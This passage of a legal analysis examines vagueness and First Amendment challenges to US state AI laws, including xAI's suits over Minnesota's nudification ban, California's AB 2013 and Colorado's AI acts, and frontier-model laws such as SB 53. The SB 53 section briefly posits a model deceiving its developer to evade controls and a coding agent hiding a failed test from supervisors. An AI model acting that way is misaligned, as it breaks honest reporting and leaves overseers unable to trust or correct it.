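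The comparison between the law's unconstitutional and constitutional applications still favors Minnesota. The First Amendment does not protect child sexual abuse images or obscenity, and Minnesota's highest court has upheld a law against sharing private sexual images without consent. A study legislators received estimated that a single AI tool had produced about 3 million photorealistic sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Minnesota noted that xAI had reported more than 70,000 cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2026 but gave no comparable count of the lawful images at stake. Without that count, a court will struggle to find that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial relative to its constitutional ones.

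The scrutiny claim concerns whether Minnesota needed this law. xAI accepts that the state may try to stop people from spreading fake nudes, but says that existing laws against distribution are enough. Minnesota answers that more than half of victims do not know who made the images, and that the injury occurs when the tool produces the picture. xAI also objects that the ban has no scienter requirement, so it threatens companies that forbid nudification and try to prevent it. A company that understands a rule perfectly can still shut down lawful features because its filters will sometimes fail, so this objection has little to do with unclear wording. MPR News (2026) reported that xAI told the court it would suspend features for Minnesota users for fear of fines.

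These objections also have different remedies. Minnesota could address vagueness by defining "substantial" skill, and overbreadth by exempting consensual images. Neither change would answer the argument that the state should punish people who spread fake nudes rather than restrict the tools used to make them.

### What makes an AI law a speech law

A developer that wants the stricter vagueness test has to show that the law affects speech. One argument is that building a model is expressive because developers choose the training material, shape how the system answers and decide what it will refuse, somewhat as an editor does. Their best support is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the U.S. Supreme Court described a platform's selection and arrangement of users' posts as expression. Justice Barrett, concurring, questioned whether that would hold if a company left the judgment to an AI system.

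xAI used a narrower argument in Minnesota. It objected to a ban on the tools of speech, and cited a 1983 case in which the Court struck down a tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replied that the newspaper in that case was a speaker, whereas xAI supplies a product with which other people make pictures. It noted that xAI itself calls Grok Imagine a "tool" and describes its output as images "that users create."

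Minnesota also relied on rulings about other technology. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit upheld a federal ban on distributing tools that break copyright locks, and compared the tools to lock picks for bookstores. In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed a product liability suit over a chatbot app. In 2026 another appeals court held that computer code for 3D-printed guns was not expressive.

What an official has to examine to decide whether a company broke a law is a better guide to whether it is a speech law than either side's label. A printing press is a tool, but a ban on presses that print criticism of the governor would still be a speech law. The minimum wage is not a speech law when it applies to newspapers, even though they are expressive businesses.

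To enforce a rule on what an AI system may output, an official has to look at the words or the picture, so the case for applying the stricter test is strongest for these rules. Minnesota argues that its ban regulates a tool's function and has nothing to do with content. That is hard to accept, because the law defines the forbidden function by what the resulting picture shows. Much of the content is unprotected, however, and the state may still win.

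Duties about how a company builds or uses a system usually affect speech less directly. An official can check whether an employer tested a hiring program for errors without judging any message. The states' description of their laws as product or consumer rules is convincing for a duty like this, even if some choices in building the program are expressive. That description would be much less convincing for a duty to design a chatbot so that it never gives "divisive" answers, because officials would have to judge the answers.

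Duties to publish information fall somewhere in between. They compel a company to speak, but courts are often lenient about factual disclosures by businesses. In March, xAI failed to block California's law on training data summaries, as Bloomberg Law reported in *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Unclear wording also does less harm in disclosure laws, because a developer unsure what a summary must contain can usually add a sentence, while one unsure whether a picture is illegal has to block it.

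Courts do not always draw this distinction carefully. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit quoted the vagueness standard for laws that affect speech when it reviewed provisions that the trial judge had not found likely to violate the First Amendment.

### The Montana and Minnesota cases

Challengers to laws on AI content have had some success in 2026, but on First Amendment grounds. Montana requires disclaimers on negative political ads that contain AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). The political committee Accountability in State Government sent flyers with photos of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained, and the state's Commissioner of Political Practices began investigating. The committee and its treasurer, former legislator Dan Bartel, sued in May.

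On September 16, Judge Susan Watters granted them a preliminary injunction. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, she found that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint. The viewpoint finding makes sense if the law covers AI-made attacks but not AI-made praise. Protecting elections was a compelling interest, but Watters held that the law was not narrowly tailored to it. The commissioner had said that the complaints would be dismissed, but that did not end the case.

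The plaintiffs also claimed that the law was vague, but the First Amendment finding does not depend on that claim, because even a clearly worded law can favor one viewpoint. The injunction protects only the committee and Bartel, so Montana can still enforce the law against others.

In Minnesota, timing has mattered more than what the laws mean. On February 9 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, refused to block the state's election deepfake law in a suit separate from X's. A state legislator had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

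The same problem hurt xAI. The governor signed the nudification ban on May 7, and xAI sued on July 27, five days before it took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused an emergency order on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4. In the September ruling, he found no irreparable harm and said the balance of harms tipped "steeply" toward the state. Gizmodo reported that he called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for the state's motion to dismiss.

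Frank therefore did not decide whether the ban is vague, and xAI had not asked him to. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists the company's claims as overbreadth and content-based restriction of speech. The state's reply does not discuss vagueness either, and it cites *Hoffman Estates* only on limiting constructions.

The ban is not in force against xAI for now. Frank refused to suspend it during the appeal, but the Eighth Circuit granted the company an injunction on October 2, as MPR News reported in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Courts normally consider the chance of success before granting such an order, so the judges may have taken xAI's free speech claims seriously, but the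 order is not evidence that they found the ban unclear.

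## How the standard applies to state AI statutes

Apart from laws on fake images, many state AI laws require companies to publish information, take care with automated decisions about people, or plan for dangerous models. On March 4, 2026, Jesus Bernal, a federal trial judge in California, ruled on a vagueness challenge to one such disclosure law.

### California's training data law

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024. Since January 1, 2026, developers that offer the public a generative AI system have had to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used to develop it. The law covers systems released since January 2022, except certain security, aviation and defense systems. The summary must cover twelve topics, including who owns the datasets or where they came from, how many data points they contain, whether they include copyrighted material or personal information, and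 when the developer collected them.

xAI sued in December 2025, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. It argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, compelled it to speak and was too vague. xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) gives the vagueness claim about two of its 25 pages, mostly questions about undefined terms. Is a "dataset" each separate collection of files, or a broad category such as everything public on the internet? Is every byte a "data point"? Should the summary run to 100 words or 100 pages? One topic is how the data serves the system's intended purpose, and xAI asked whether it had to reveal its strategy for valuing data or could simply say that the data improves the model.

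Bernal found that the vagueness claim was unlikely to succeed. His strongest reason, in the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, is the statute's list of topics. "High-level summary" may be unclear by itself, but a developer can see from the list what to write about.

Bernal was less convincing on "dataset." He observed that xAI used the word easily throughout its complaint, but people can use a word easily without knowing how to count what it describes. Most people know what a room is, for example, but many would hesitate over whether to count a hallway. His better point was that xAI had not alleged that the term was ambiguous by industry standards. The law also lets developers give the number of data points in general ranges, so they don't need an exact count. They would still have to choose a unit, since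 a web page could be one data point or thousands, and a sensible developer would state which unit it used.

OpenAI and xAI have both written these summaries, describing their data in broad groups such as public internet data (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). California might still decide that the summaries give too little detail, but they make it harder to argue that nobody can tell what the law requires.

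xAI's strongest argument concerned the words "not limited to," which come just before the twelve topics. It said a developer has no way of knowing what else to include. Bernal answered that Ninth Circuit precedent allows laws that list no factors at all, so an incomplete list should be good enough. That comparison is doubtful. Factors guide a decision that someone is going to make anyway, whereas this list sets out what a company must publish, and a company cannot write about a topic that nobody has named. If California penalized a developer for leaving out a thirteenth topic, the developer would have a good as-applied claim for lack of fair notice. But that is a weak reason to block the twelve topics that the law does name.

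Bernal left other questions for later because the record was thin. The law refers in one place to data used to "train" a system and in another to data used in its "development," which xAI said is a much larger category. He wanted evidence of what the legislature intended and how the industry uses the two terms. xAI also asked whether it had to describe the data behind systems it licensed from other developers, but it had not alleged that it licensed any.

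He refused to answer that last question partly because he understood xAI to be bringing only an as-applied challenge, although its motion had called the law vague "both facially and as applied." The difference probably did not change the result, because a facial challenger has to show that the law sets no usable standard, which is hard to do when the law lists twelve topics.

On free speech, Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between products. He therefore asked whether the law directly advances a substantial state interest without being more extensive than necessary. He saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this claim but did not find it likely.

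The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Her question is mainly about compelled speech, though the words "not limited to" make it harder to answer.

The judges will also have to deal with their court's ruling on the children's design code, which came eight days after Bernal's. That ruling's stricter method favors xAI, but unlike "material detriment," most of AB 2013's topics are facts a developer can find out, such as when it collected its data and whether it paid for the data.

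AB 2013's disclosure duty stays in force during the appeal. The law has no penalty of its own, and a legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, a general California statute on business practices.

### Colorado's first AI act

Colorado's SB 24-205 went well beyond disclosure. It required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from "algorithmic discrimination," and it also imposed duties on deployers, the businesses that use such systems. Each violation carried a $20,000 penalty. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024, while expressing reservations, and the legislature later delayed its start to June 30, 2026. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the United States joined the case as a plaintiff.

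xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the act's main terms were inadequately defined. The act defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of a listed trait, such as race, age or disability, whether actual or perceived. xAI asked who has to do the perceiving, and how unlawful treatment differs from unlawful impact.

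The word "unlawful" resolves much of this because it refers to existing discrimination law. Courts have long distinguished between treating people differently because of a trait and using a neutral practice that harms one group more. In another part of the complaint, xAI argued that federal and Colorado statutes already prohibit discriminatory outcomes in the same areas. That argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that a definition borrowed from those statutes has no clear meaning.

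Borrowing a standard from another area of law can still cause problems, as it did when California took "best interests of children" from family law. Discrimination law usually applies to the results of a single employer or lender, but the developer of a general-purpose model may never see its customers' results. Colorado reduced this problem by limiting the developer's duty to known or reasonably foreseeable risks from "intended and contracted uses."

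The act also had an exception for widening a pool of applicants or customers to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." xAI asked how far back the history goes and whether it includes the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the nineteenth century. The act did not specify, so the exception was unclear on this point. But that mattered only to those who wanted to use the exception, most of whom would have been employers or schools recruiting people, not developers.

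xAI's attack on "high-risk" is weaker because it objects to the term's breadth rather than its clarity. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about things like a job, a loan, housing or medical care. A substantial factor included "any use" of AI to generate content that served as a basis for the decision. xAI called this so amorphous that it covered virtually every use of AI in these areas.

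xAI also stated in its complaint that Grok, its chatbot, was a high-risk system and that xAI was a developer under the act. It had a reason to do so. A company that sues before enforcement has to show that the law threatens it. It doesn't have to concede that the law clearly covers it, since conduct that is "arguably" covered can be enough. In the California case, Bernal found that xAI could sue in part because the attorney general had not disavowed enforcement, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*. By pleading that Grok was plainly covered, xAI made it easier to get into court but harder to argue that it could not tell whether the act applied. Under *Hoffman Estates*, it could not rely on the doubts of other companies.

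A covered company could still argue that the act was unclear about what it had to do. "Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard for negligence, and courts have applied it to car crashes and defective products for generations, so businesses have a great deal of guidance about what is reasonable on a road or in a factory. Developers have no comparable body of cases on how many bias tests to run on a language model or how large a remaining disparity is acceptable. This makes the standard harder to follow, but courts rarely treat that difficulty as a constitutional problem, because the meaning of reasonable care has always developed case by case. A $20,000 penalty for each violation makes the uncertainty more costly but does not necessarily make the law quasi-criminal.

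The act's most open-ended wording was in its disclosure rules, which required developers to describe a system's "harmful or inappropriate uses." Existing law gives some meaning to "harmful," but "inappropriate" could include anything an official dislikes. A developer could have protected itself by listing more uses, so the practical burden was modest.

xAI's remaining argument was about arbitrary enforcement. The attorney general, Philip Weiser, had exclusive authority to enforce the act and could also issue rules to implement it. xAI said this let him decide what the law meant and then punish people for breaking it. *Hoffman Estates* points the other way, because the Court there expected regulations to clarify an economic law. Having one enforcer also spares companies from conflicting interpretations by different prosecutors. The act only allowed Weiser to make rules, however, and did not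 require him to. If he had started enforcing it without any, xAI's objection would have been much stronger.

xAI quoted Weiser, who had called the act "really problematic" in August 2025. The remark is weak support for the vagueness claim, because an official can think a law is unwise without finding it unclear.

### The replacement law and the paused lawsuit

No court ruled on these arguments before Colorado replaced the act. Polis signed SB 26-189 on May 14, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the new act drops the "high-risk" framework and regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead. The new duties mostly concern transparency, documentation and consumers' rights.

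The new law covers technology that processes personal data and produces output, such as a score or ranking, that helps someone make a decision about an individual. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, developers have duties when their technology is used to "materially influence" decisions in listed areas, including education, employment, housing, lending, insurance and health care. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes that developers and deployers can be liable for discrimination under existing laws, according to their relative fault. This removes most of what xAI challenged as vague, because the law no longer imposes a separate duty of care based on the old definition of algorithmic discrimination.

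"Materially influence" is now the phrase most open to a vagueness challenge. Suppose a bank's software ranks loan applicants, and a loan officer looks at the ranking only after forming a view. Whether the ranking materially influenced the decision is a question of degree, but *Johnson* allows such questions when they concern actual conduct, as this one does. An official can also investigate the ranking's influence by asking how often loan officers depart from it.

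Rules could settle many of these borderline cases. Weiser scheduled a hearing on proposed rules for October 26, 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). A rule with examples, or a test for when human review is independent enough, would help most.

The lawsuit is on hold, and accounts differ on what happens next. After Weiser and xAI agreed to a pause, a magistrate judge granted it on April 27 in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026). The order bars Weiser from starting any enforcement or investigation over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. It applies to the old act and to any replacement enacted in the same legislative session, so it appears to cover SB 26-189.

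xAI has to make that request within 28 days of a certain event, but the order's wording allows two readings of which one. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) took it to be either the adoption of final rules or the passage of a replacement law. On that reading, the deadline would have fallen in June. Baker McKenzie took it to be the adoption of final rules under either the old act or its successor. The second reading makes more sense, because a deadline tied to rulemaking lets the court see any narrowing rules before it judges the law.

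Sources also differ on whether the suit delays the new law itself. Davis Wright Tremaine, which represents xAI in the California case, wrote that the law would take effect in January "unless delayed" by the suit. In October, Mills reported that enforcement was suspended. The April order restrains Weiser but does not change when companies' duties begin. Unless the court changes that date, the duties will apply from January 1, but Weiser cannot pursue violations during the protected period. The order is not limited to violations by xAI, so other companies seem to benefit too.

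### Laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate companies that build the most powerful models. No court seems to have ruled yet on whether any of them is too vague, so their wording is the best guide to how they would fare.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines its coverage with numbers that a company can calculate. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers can afford lawyers and engineers to interpret the law, which is the Supreme Court's usual reason for reviewing business rules leniently.

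The definition of "catastrophic risk" also uses numbers, but only for the severity of the incident. It covers a "foreseeable and material" risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, through certain causes such as help with making a biological weapon. The definition gives no number for how likely the incident must be, so a one-in-a-thousand chance might seem material to one engineer and negligible to another.

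That resembles the unspecified level of risk in *Johnson*. A ban on any model that posed a catastrophic risk would be open to a serious challenge, but SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce such risks, and then to follow it. The developer sets its own thresholds. If a company promises "appropriate" safeguards and the meaning is later disputed, it will have trouble arguing that the statute is vague, because the company chose the word.

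The duty to report safety incidents leaves more to judgment. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. One type of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk." If a coding agent hides a failed test from its supervisors, engineers could reasonably disagree about whether that qualifies. A cautious company can report doubtful cases, which costs much less than withdrawing a product.

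SB 53 has no general intent requirement, but its ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts some good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A state agency recommends updates to the main definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

In 2025, New York's legislature approved a bill much more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge. It would have barred developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm." Before release, a developer would have had to judge how much risk of a disaster a regulator would later call unreasonable. Courts ask similar questions in negligence cases, but usually after an accident, when the facts are known. Amendments later dropped this ban and brought the act closer to SB 53.

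The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The short deadline makes unclear wording a bigger problem than in California, because a company has less time to investigate an incident or ask for advice. New York has set up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and guidance from that office on borderline incidents would help.

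Illinois's law also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor could warn a company of a problem before the state does. But an auditor's opinion doesn't bind the attorney general or a court, so it cannot cure a vague duty. How useful the audits are will depend largely on whether auditors check a company against its own published commitments or against a general idea of good practice.

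The table compares these laws on the considerations that matter most for a vagueness claim.

| Law | Clearest terms | Most open terms | Intent and penalties | Who can clarify | Where it is most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Twelve disclosure topics | "High-level," "not limited to" | No intent requirement or penalty of its own | Mainly courts | A penalty for omitting an unlisted topic |
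| Colorado SB 24-205 (replaced) | Listed areas of decision; link to existing discrimination law | "Reasonable care," "inappropriate uses" | Known or foreseeable risks; $20,000 per violation | Attorney general, by rule | Enforcement before any rules existed |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Listed areas of decision | "Materially influence" | Discrimination liability follows fault under existing law | Attorney general, by rule | Decisions in which AI played a minor part |
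| California SB 53 | Computing and revenue thresholds | "Material" risk | Good-faith exception for some statements; up to $1 million per violation | Legislature, for main definitions | Reports of deceptive model behavior |
| New York RAISE Act | Revenue threshold; 72-hour deadline | Which incidents are serious enough to report | Up to $1 million for a first violation | State oversight office, through guidance | Borderline incidents under a short deadline |
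| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | The standard auditors apply | Depends on the duty | Auditors, but not with binding effect | Audits against general good practice |
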